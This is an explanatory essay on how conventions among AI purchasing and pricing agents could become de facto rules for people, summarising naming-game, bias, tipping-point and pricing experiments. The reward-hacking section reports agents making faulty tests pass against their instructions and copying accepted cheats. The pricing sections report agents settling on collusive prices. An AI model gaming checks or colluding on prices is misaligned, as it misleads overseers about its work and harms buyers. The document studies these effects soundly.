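# How Conventions Among AI Agents Can Become Rules for People

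## What it means for a convention among AI agents to become a rule

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to buy, negotiate or take other actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Companies now offer agents that compare prices, reorder stock, book travel and pay invoices. As more agents deal with one another and with the same shops and suppliers, they can settle into conventions, such as how long an offer stays open, what unit a price refers to and what counts as a serious bid. Some of these conventions could come to govern what people can do, including people who don't use an agent, even though no legislature enacted them.

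In a hypothetical case, AI purchasing agents buy building supplies online for hundreds of firms. The suppliers' quotes give a price and a quantity but no expiry time. Over some months, the agents come to treat a quote as lapsed after 30 seconds, so they either accept within that time or ask for a new one. The suppliers' software adapts by releasing the reserved stock and recalculating the price after 30 seconds. Nobody announced the practice, no contract mentions it and no statute requires it. Then a human buyer at a small building firm, working without an agent, receives a quote of $4,000, checks the quantities with a colleague and accepts after two minutes. The supplier replies that the quote has lapsed and the price is now $4,300. Whether the buyer missed a deadline depends on whether the 30-second limit is a rule or only a convention among the agents and suppliers' software.

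### Convention, norm, usage, custom and enacted law

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) begins with coordination problems. In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one set of matching choices would work. In one of his examples, the telephone service in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes. One party had to call back while the other waited; if both called, neither got through. Residents settled on the original caller calling back, though the reverse would have worked as well.

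The 30-second quote has the same structure. Suppose a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent must each assume that a quote lasts either 30 seconds or five minutes. If their assumptions match, the sale goes smoothly and each side scores 1. If the supplier's agent assumes 30 seconds and the buyer's agent assumes five minutes, the acceptance arrives after the goods have gone. In the opposite mismatch, the buyer's agent discards a quote that is still valid, and the supplier holds stock unnecessarily. Each side scores 0 in both mismatches. In each cell below, the supplier's score comes first.

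| | Buyer's agent: 30 seconds | Buyer's agent: five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent: 30 seconds | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier's agent: five minutes | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both cells in which the two sides match are equilibria, because neither side gains by moving alone. Lewis defined a coordination equilibrium slightly more strictly, as one in which nobody would be better off if any one party, oneself or another, had acted differently. Each side therefore wants the other to keep to the pattern too.

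An agent chooses between the options based on what it expects other agents to do. If a share *p* of buyers' agents work to 30 seconds, a supplier's agent can expect a score of *p* from doing the same and 1 − *p* from allowing five minutes, so 30 seconds is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Suppose matching on five minutes is somewhat better for everyone and scores 1.2 instead of 1. The threshold rises only to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, so an inferior convention can hold quite firmly. Where nine buyers' agents in ten already work to 30 seconds, the shorter time yields an expected score of 0.9 and the longer one 0.12.

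A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, when another way would have worked as well or nearly as well. Lewis's full definition also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others conform, knows that the others know this, and so on. That requirement is demanding for software. For AI agents, it is enough that an agent's choice depends on some prediction or record of what its counterparts do. The convention suits the parties whose scores are in the table, and the table has no score for the human buyer.

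A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct whose breach brings disapproval or another sanction. With a mere convention, the only penalty for departing from it is the failure to coordinate. If the suppliers' agents begin refusing to give quotes to any customer who has twice accepted late, the 30-second limit becomes closer to a norm, because breaching it now brings a response beyond the lost sale. A refusal to deal is a sanction whether or not software can disapprove of anyone.

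A convention can gain legal force through a contract if it counts as a usage of trade, which is a practice that people in a trade follow so regularly that parties may expect it to apply to their contract. A court can read a usage into an agreement that does not mention it, though the parties can generally exclude it. This could matter to the human buyer because, in common-law systems, an offer with no stated expiry ordinarily stays open for a reasonable time, and the habits of a trade help to show what is reasonable.

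Custom goes further, because it is a general practice that a legal system treats as a source of binding law. It can therefore apply to people whose contracts were not made against the background of that practice, or who made no contract at all. The tests for custom are strict and differ between legal systems. Unlike all of these, enacted law is made by an authorised body through a formal act, in fixed words, and it can bind people before anyone has practised it. The same behaviour can fall under several of these headings. Driving on the left in Britain, for example, is both a convention and a statutory requirement.

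### What "binding" can mean

People may comply with a rule because refusing would do them too much harm. If every supplier reprices after 30 seconds, the buyer can answer faster, pay whatever the next price is, or get an agent. A de facto rule is one that people must follow in practice although no public authority enacted it. Having to follow a rule in practice does not by itself create an obligation to follow it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a gunman's victim, who was obliged to hand over the money but had no obligation to do so.

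Courts may also enforce the rule. If the building firm sues for its $300 and the judge holds that the quote had lapsed, the 30-second limit has acquired legal force, at least between those parties. Incorporation is the step by which a court, a statute or a regulator gives legal effect to an existing practice.

A separate question is whether anyone has good reason to obey the convention, apart from the consequences of refusing and what a judge would do. A short deadline may be fair to everybody if prices for steel and timber change by the minute and other customers are waiting for the reserved stock. But the buyer had never heard of the deadline and had no easy way of finding out about it, which weakens the case for obeying it.

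A convention can be a rule in one of these senses but not in another. The firm may be legally in the right and still pay the extra $300 because a lawsuit would cost more. A court may enforce a usage that few people would defend on its merits. So evidence that people comply does not show that a court would make them, and neither shows that they ought to. A claim that the conventions of AI agents "bind" people needs market evidence if "bind" means that people comply in practice, judgments and statutes if it means that a court would make them comply, and an argument about fairness or consent if it means that they ought to.

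### Agent commerce in late 2026 and the missing author

Agents already buy things for many people, though they account for a very small part of trade. The most prominent is Meta's Muse, a personal agent that shops and runs other errands. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), which covered the same results later that month, reported that shopping was the most common use and that purchases averaged over $200.

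Agents still place a small share of orders, even on the busiest shopping weekend of the year. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count from a company that screens online orders for fraud, shows agents placing 197 times as many orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, but that growth apparently started from almost nothing. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) also puts the agents' share of transactions at under 1%. Any rule-making by agents in consumer markets is therefore mostly hypothetical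 for now.

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), an essay published in November, approaches the political difficulty through Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes called the person who acts for another the actor, and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds the author. When an actor makes an agreement with authority, "he bindeth thereby the author". An AI agent fits this description well enough. A principal authorises it to buy or negotiate, and is the author of each bargain it makes within that authority, and so is bound by it.

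Many thousands of separate dealings between agents produce a market price, a usual set of conditions and a common view of which bids deserve an answer. Baronchelli argues that nobody authorised these prevailing terms, even though someone authorised each bargain. The terms still limit what principals can agree to, because their agents have to work within them.

Companies have focused on authorising individual purchases. Meta requires users to approve each purchase Muse makes, even if they have already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Birch describes Mastercard as working on ways to trace any action by an agent back to the consumer's explicit consent. Both measures help to establish who ordered the goods, but neither gives anyone a say in how long a quote stays open. Requiring approval for each purchase could even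 conflict with the convention, since a shopper who takes two minutes to approve would be in the same position as the building firm's buyer.

Human markets have always had conventions that nobody authorised, such as the going rate for a plumber, so the argument needs more than the absence of an author. Baronchelli notes in passing that most exchanges between agents will never be seen by a person. People who trade for themselves at least encounter the practices they follow, and can complain about them or bargain their way round them. A principal whose agent does the trading sees only the outcome. The difference is one of degree, since few cardholders have read their card network's rules, but it affects whether silence can count as consent.

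A defender of the prevailing terms might also say that anyone who sends an agent into a market accepts that market's conventions, much as a broker's client does. This argument has some force for principals, but none for the human buyer in the two-minute acceptance case, who didn't send an agent.

### Conventions, protocols and common design

A convention that arises among agents has no written specification and no owner. It is easily confused with a protocol, which is a specification of how software systems exchange messages, usually written by a company or a standards body. If a protocol set quotes to expire after 30 seconds, an unhappy buyer would know whom to petition, and the owner could change the figure by publishing a new version.

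*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the rules a platform sets for the agents it hosts and the patterns that form as agents interact, including shared conventions. The platform's rules cover what agents may do, what they can see, how the platform settles conflicts and what follows a violation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent when it arises through the interaction of the system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts considered separately. A convention among agents can be emergent in this sense, but a deadline that a platform writes into its rules is not.

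Agents may also behave alike because one company built them. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November. If Meta had set Muse to abandon any quote after 30 seconds, more than half of those orders would follow the same deadline because of a product decision at Meta. Lewis's account suggests that we can distinguish this from a convention by changing what the counterparties do. If most of them moved to five minutes, agents following a convention would drift towards five minutes too, while agents with a fixed setting would stay at 30 seconds.

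In practice the categories mix. A protocol may include a field for a quote's expiry time without setting the value, in which case the agents' habit of entering "30" is a convention. Firms may also adopt a protocol mainly because other firms have, which makes its adoption a convention even though its contents are not. Protocols do not cover most of what agents do at present. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through stores' ordinary web pages and 20% through a commerce protocol, whereas in early September the web pages had carried only 15%. Such a large change in under three months suggests that the technical arrangements are far from settled.

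It also means that most of these purchases involve an agent and a shop's checkout page, not a second agent. Lee and colleagues argue that agent societies in the full sense do not yet exist, meaning large populations of autonomous agents that pursue separate objectives under shared rules and interact over time. The 30-second case assumes a somewhat more developed market than today's.

### From habit to rule

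If a habit among agents becomes a rule for people, it does so in stages. First, agents that meet repeatedly settle on one of several ways of acting, as populations of language models have done in experiments with arbitrary names. They then converge on important trade terms, such as prices and deadlines. Once most counterparties use the same term, firms build their stock and pricing systems around it, and a person who wants a different term finds few sellers willing to offer one.

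Private bodies may then begin to enforce the convention. A marketplace can suspend accounts and a trade association can expel members, and merchants used such sanctions long before computers. Later a court or regulator may incorporate the practice into law. With agents, a judge must first decide whether what machines do counts as the practice of the people behind them, a difficulty that older trades did not raise. Some technical conventions have already moved partway toward becoming rules. One is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. It began in 1994 as an informal understanding among people who ran such programs, and it has since gained some legal effect.

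The stages need not come in this order, and a practice can stop at any of them. A marketplace could impose the 30-second limit on its first day of business, before any convention had formed. A legislature could also stop the process early by setting how long a quote to a human buyer must stay open.

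## How groups of AI agents settle on a convention

Researchers have tested the first stage, in which agents that meet repeatedly come to act alike, most directly. Most use the naming game, in which a group has to settle on a name for something, and any name works if everyone uses it. The game extends Lewis's coordination problem to a whole population. Each agent scores only by matching the partner it happens to meet. It can't see the whole group and earns nothing for group-wide agreement.

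### How the game works

The computer scientist Luc Steels introduced naming games in 1995. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version as a theoretical baseline. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. A program picks two agents at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Failed exchanges spread words through the group and successful ones remove competing words, until only one word is left.

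Experiments with language models mostly follow a version from studies of human volunteers, in which both partners choose at once:

1. The program gives every agent the same pool of names and an empty memory.
2. It picks two agents at random.
3. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's memory records both choices, the result and the agent's score. When the memory is full, the oldest encounter drops out.
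6. The program picks another pair and repeats the steps until almost every pair matches.

When two agents choose from ten names with no history to guide them, they pick the same name about one time in ten, so each loses 35 points per encounter on average. An agent breaks even once a third of its partners use the name it picks.

Four agents and two names, Q and M, are enough to show a group beginning to agree. Suppose the first encounters go as follows.

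| Encounter | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chooses Q, B chooses M | No match: both lose 50 |
| 2 | C chooses M, D chooses M | Match: both gain 100 |
| 3 | A chooses M, C chooses M | Match: both gain 100 |
| 4 | B chooses Q, D chooses M | No match: both lose 50 |

The outcomes of the first two encounters are random. In the third, A switches to M because Q has just failed, while C repeats the name that worked. B also switches after its failure, but it switches to Q just as the others are moving to M. The group now leans towards M, although no agent has seen more than two of the four encounters.

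### Agreement without a coordinator

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with three versions of Meta's Llama model and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters and had a memory of five encounters. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own score, without mentioning that it belonged to a group or how the program chose its partners. They also shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every encounter, so that agents could not agree simply by taking the first one.

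For each of the four models, groups of agents settled on a single letter. At first several letters were about equally popular and few pairs matched, and then one letter quickly displaced the rest. Three of the models reached agreement by about round 15, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. If a round is 24 pairings, as in the same researchers' later papers, each agent needed about 30 encounters. Groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing from 26 letters also agreed.

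The naming game is a well-known experiment, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the agents negotiate at all or only reproduce a result from that data. Bin Tareaf ran the game on open models. When all agents saw the ten names in the same order, they agreed mainly because they already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

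When agents agree because they share a preference, the result is closer to common design than to convention. But Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their result. Memorisation is harder to rule out, though it matters less for trade than for social science, because suppliers would face the same habit whether the agents had worked it out or read about it.

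### How neutral agents form a biased group

Every model's groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though the letters are interchangeable. Individual preference sometimes explains this. When the whole alphabet was available, groups settled on A, which single agents already preferred. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters before play began, and their groups still favoured particular ones. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to favour an option more than its members' individual preferences would predict.

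Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 using only two names, Q and M. In their first encounter, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the second, they chose M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the memories an agent could have by then. Agents repeated a name after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, with little difference between the letters. In the third encounter, the chance of choosing M rose to 56.3%.

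The four-agent game helps show what changed. The table below applies the probabilities the researchers measured to each agent's memory after the fourth encounter. The last column shows the same game with the letters swapped, so that Q has the lucky start instead of M.

| Agent | Its two encounters | Chance of choosing M next, if M leads | Chance of choosing Q next, if Q leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed with the other name, then matched on the leading one | 100% | 99.6% |
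| B | Failed with the leading name, then failed with the other | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| C | Matched twice on the leading name | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| D | Matched on the leading name, then failed with it | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Average | | about 75% | about 63% |

Luck is the same in both columns, but M keeps its lead more easily than Q. Nearly four-fifths of the gap comes from agent B, which has failed once with each name. An agent in that position usually returns to M but returns to Q less than half the time, and nothing in the rules of the game accounts for the difference. Each extra choice of M produces more matches on M. Those matches fill other agents' memories, and the preference for M grows until the whole group uses it.

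### Why group size matters

Flint and colleagues asked what happens to this bias as groups grow. Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would cost too much, so they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words, given every memory an agent could have. An agent that remembers up to five encounters has 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. Simulated agents then made choices using the recorded probabilities, and in checks their behavior closely matched that of groups of live agents.

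The experiments used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had. Others favoured one word even though single agents were neutral, or settled on the word that single agents liked less. The results also differed between models. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents leaned towards "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents towards "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings.

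Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 59.9% in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten and 98.1% in groups of 100. In groups of 1,000 it was effectively certain. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

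In a small group, a word that gets lucky in the first few encounters can fill everyone's memory within a few rounds. In a large group the luck averages out, and the model's leanings decide the result. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. Then

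d*x*ₖ/d*t* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) − *x*ₖ

The double sum counts agents arriving in state *k*, and the last term counts those leaving it. The equation has no random element, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome. The agents may not reach agreement, and large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young" often failed to settle on either.

A developer who tests a single agent with no history learns about only one of 1,365 possible memories. The group's bias comes from the other 1,364 and from how often play leads agents to each one. Testing one small group may not be enough either. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed that preference.

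Still, Flint and colleagues were able to predict the outcome by measuring all of one model's responses and then calculating the effect of repeated encounters. Their method assumes that every agent runs on the same model and that the tester knows which options the group will face. A real market would seldom meet both conditions.

If a 30-second expiry were the favoured option in this sense, a large market might settle on it almost every time, even if no buyer or supplier wanted it. But in these experiments the two words in each pair were worth the same to every agent, whereas a deadline that lost sales would lower the agents' scores. The experiments do not measure how strong a bias must be to outweigh such a loss.

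### How many dissenters it takes to change a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter indefinitely. To test how firmly groups held to a convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The share of these committed dissenters needed to overturn the convention, called the critical mass, ranged from 2% in a Llama 3 group (one agent in 48) to 67% in a Llama 2 group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker of their two letters without any dissenters. In general, the letter that groups tended to choose when starting fresh was also harder to dislodge.

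In a 2018 experiment with human volunteers, Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. Researchers have not found a typical threshold for AI agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that even within one AI model, the threshold depends on the direction of the change. In one case, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

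In a market, the dissenters could all come from one company. If Meta updated Muse to treat every quote as open for five minutes, the agents that placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in late November would all change their behaviour together. That share would exceed many of the thresholds in these experiments. But an agent that switches letters only misses a few matches, whereas firms build systems around a deadline and would have to pay to change them.

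### When the agents run on different models

All these groups consisted of copies of one model, whereas a real market would include different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 agents, with eight agents from each of three models in the same family. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label unique to its model, so no two models began in agreement. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven families they tested, the group most often adopted the label of the most capable model. In games with only two models, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time.

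The researchers attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to the majority in their own memory. If 14 of an agent's last 20 labels are the same, a larger model will choose that label well over 70% of the time. A few contrary labels therefore change its output less, while it keeps adding its own label to other agents' memories. When Minegishi and colleagues combined three models of similar size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, so no model had a clear lead. In *KoAGE* (2026), which tests how models coin Korean words, two of the four models in mixed groups proposed 25 of the 31 names that the groups came to share.

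A firm that pays for a stronger agent might therefore gain some influence over the market's habits without trying to. This is only an inference from an experiment that used meaningless labels and gave each model an equal number of agents. In a market, a cheap model could make up for its weakness by being far more common.

Mixing models can also weaken a shared bias. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied agents that see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. When their outputs had little randomness, ten identical agents choosing investments quickly converged on portfolios tilted towards American companies. In a simpler two-option choice, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents reached a weaker consensus than single-model groups. The realistic debates lasted only seven rounds, while the label games ran for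 up to 60, so diversity may delay agreement more than prevent it.

### When people are in the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in groups of 24 and varied the share of agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were.

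| Agents in the group | Agreement compared with people alone | Whose wording prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher | Mostly people's |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower | Neither side fully adapted |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | Neither side fully adapted |
| 75% | About 4% higher | The agents' |

Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 75% agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the 75% groups used the final description but said they agreed with it less than people in the groups with few agents did. When agents made up a smaller share of the group, people were reluctant to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but this reluctance faded when agents were the large majority. So people can follow a convention because most of the group uses it, even if they don't think it is a good one. However, the samples are small,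 with only six people in each group with 75% agents, and all the agents came from one model family.

The agents' influence again depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents in the 33.3% groups with a smaller model, agreement returned to about the level seen in groups of only people. The smaller model did not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people converged among themselves.

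Joining an agents' convention can also be difficult. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game in which one partner describes a shape and the other picks it out. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% accuracy, and pairs of GPT-5 agents from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs, with one person and one agent, started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six, while the agents kept writing descriptions of more than 50 words and mostly repeated them from round to round. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short, human-sounding descriptions, the mixed pairs' descriptions matched those of human pairs in length, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate.

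The human buyer whose quote lapsed had a simpler problem, because anyone who knows about a 30-second limit can understand it. A convention about how to word a specification or describe a defect could shut people out even if they could read all the agents' messages.

### Conduct and message formats

In the naming game, no choice is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents also copy conduct that their instructions forbid. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

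Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled the code as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without labels, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

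Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may simply learn from the record a method that works. Agents copied identical code far more often when it was labeled "accepted", which supports the first explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated, which supports the second. Warnings didn't always stop cheating either. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

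These results do not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and relied mainly on one OpenAI model. The habit also faded without the shared record. When new agents took over a new problem with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had not.

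The finding suggests that a trading practice could spread despite a written rule against it, as long as the system that checks the work accepts it. For example, a marketplace might require quotes to stay open for five minutes but still process orders as usual when suppliers' agents withdraw their quotes after 30 seconds. If other agents can see that those withdrawals succeed, the written rule may not stop them from doing the same.

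Agents can also write down the conventions they agree on. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, an early system for doing this. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts in ordinary English. Each exchange cost two cents on average. The agents then negotiated a fixed format. The request gave a place and a date, and the reply gave the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent wrote a short program to handle the messages, so they could exchange them without calling a language model. Agreeing on the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, which the savings covered within three uses.

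The researchers then ran 100 agents on three models and let them share descriptions of the formats they had worked out. Agents that had never dealt with each other began using the same formats for the same tasks. A thousand requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used ordinary language throughout. The researchers had connected the agents by hand but did not write the formats.

These formats are written protocols that spread from agent to agent as a convention would. The savings give each agent a reason to keep using the format the others already use. The tour company's agent and the weather agent had no reason to disagree about Celsius or millimetres, but a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent want different prices, even though both may gain from a deal.

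## How pricing and bargaining agents settle the terms of trade

In the naming game, every name is worth the same to the agents, and their choice harms nobody outside the group. With prices, sellers gain at buyers' expense if they all charge more. Each seller can also gain, at least for a while, by charging slightly less than the others, which could keep prices at the competitive level. In many experiments, pricing agents still settle on higher prices, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

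### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose four suppliers sell similar insulation panels, and each panel costs its supplier $100. Each supplier's agent posts a price once a week for the same 1,000 customers. Customers prefer cheaper panels but are somewhat attached to particular suppliers, and some buy nothing if prices are high. The profits below come from the market model in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), scaled up to dollars and rounded.

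| Prices this week | Supplier A's profit | Each other supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge $133 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| All four charge $205 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A charges $150, the others $205 | $34,000 | $8,000 |

The competitive price is $133, because at that level no supplier can raise this week's profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is $205, which a single owner of all four firms would choose.

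When everyone charges $205, supplier A can make an extra $14,000 this week by cutting its price to $150. Suppose the other agents respond by charging $133 for a while, and A does the same. Each week at $133, A earns $12,000 less than the $20,000 it earned at $205. A still comes out $2,000 ahead if the low prices last one week, but loses $10,000 overall if they last two. An agent that expects a price cut to bring at least two weeks of low prices will therefore stay at $205, and so will the others if they expect the same.

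Patience matters as well. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Even if the low prices lasted for ever, the cut would pay whenever

14,000 > 12,000 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 12,000 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which is true when *δ* is below about 0.54. An agent that cares only about this week's profit always cuts. The threat also fails if the other agents can't see the cut or don't react to it.

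Economists call this tacit collusion. Sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. This differs from Lewis's coordination problems because each supplier would gain in any single week by undercutting the $205 price, and keeps to it only because of how it expects the others to respond in later weeks. The suppliers could sustain $180 in the same way, so which high price they keep to is a matter of convention. The price also works like a social norm among the sellers, since undercutting it brings a penalty, but the customers who pay it have no part in the convention or the norm.

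### Learning to punish a price cut

The experiment that started most of this research used much simpler software than a language model. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. They gave two sellers' programs 15 possible prices each. Each program kept a table with a cell for every combination of the two latest prices and the price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. A cell held the program's estimate of the present and future profit from that choice. After each period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

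new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the next period)

Here *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ* was 0.95 in the main experiments. The last term lets a program learn that undercutting is a mistake. If a price cut earns a large profit now but is followed by a price war, the low estimates for the price war pull down the estimate for the cut. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

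Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% if the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. In the panel market, an average profit of $14,000 would be a gain of (14 − 8)/(20 − 8), or 50%. Over a wide range of learning settings, the programs' average gains were between 70% and 90%.

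High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period after both had finished learning. In this market each unit cost 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. When both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program responded to the cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. If the first cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the next period, as one would expect if they were punishing the cut and not just returning to their earlier prices.

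The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. When they had no memory of past prices, their profit gain was only slightly more than the limited choice of prices would produce. When the researchers reduced *δ* to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. Adding sellers reduced the gain less, from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

These results are good evidence of a convention. Each program's price depended on what the other had done, and pairs with different histories settled on different prices, from about 1.62 to 1.97. The main practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. With moderate settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to finish learning, or almost a century if they set one price an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

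### Language models and the wording of instructions

Language models don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw the product's cost, its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, and notes it had written for itself. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also software.

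The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. Both encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were considerably higher with the first, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also answered "yes" every time they were asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the sentence added in the second version gave agents no new information and apparently changed only what they focused on.

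The agents' notes about avoiding price wars partly explain their high prices. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. These effects are real but small. The agents also retaliated much more mildly than the Q-learning programs did. Under the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next period was only about one cent lower. The response was even weaker under the second prompt.

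The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and the profits they report work out to a gain of about 43% on Calvano and colleagues' measure. Those profits are lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits but still far above the competitive level.

A shopkeeper could contribute to this without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A shopkeeper can take little assurance from that answer, because nobody in these experiments asked the agents to collude either.

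### When prices fall back

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that break collusion. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which its prompt told it to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
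| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
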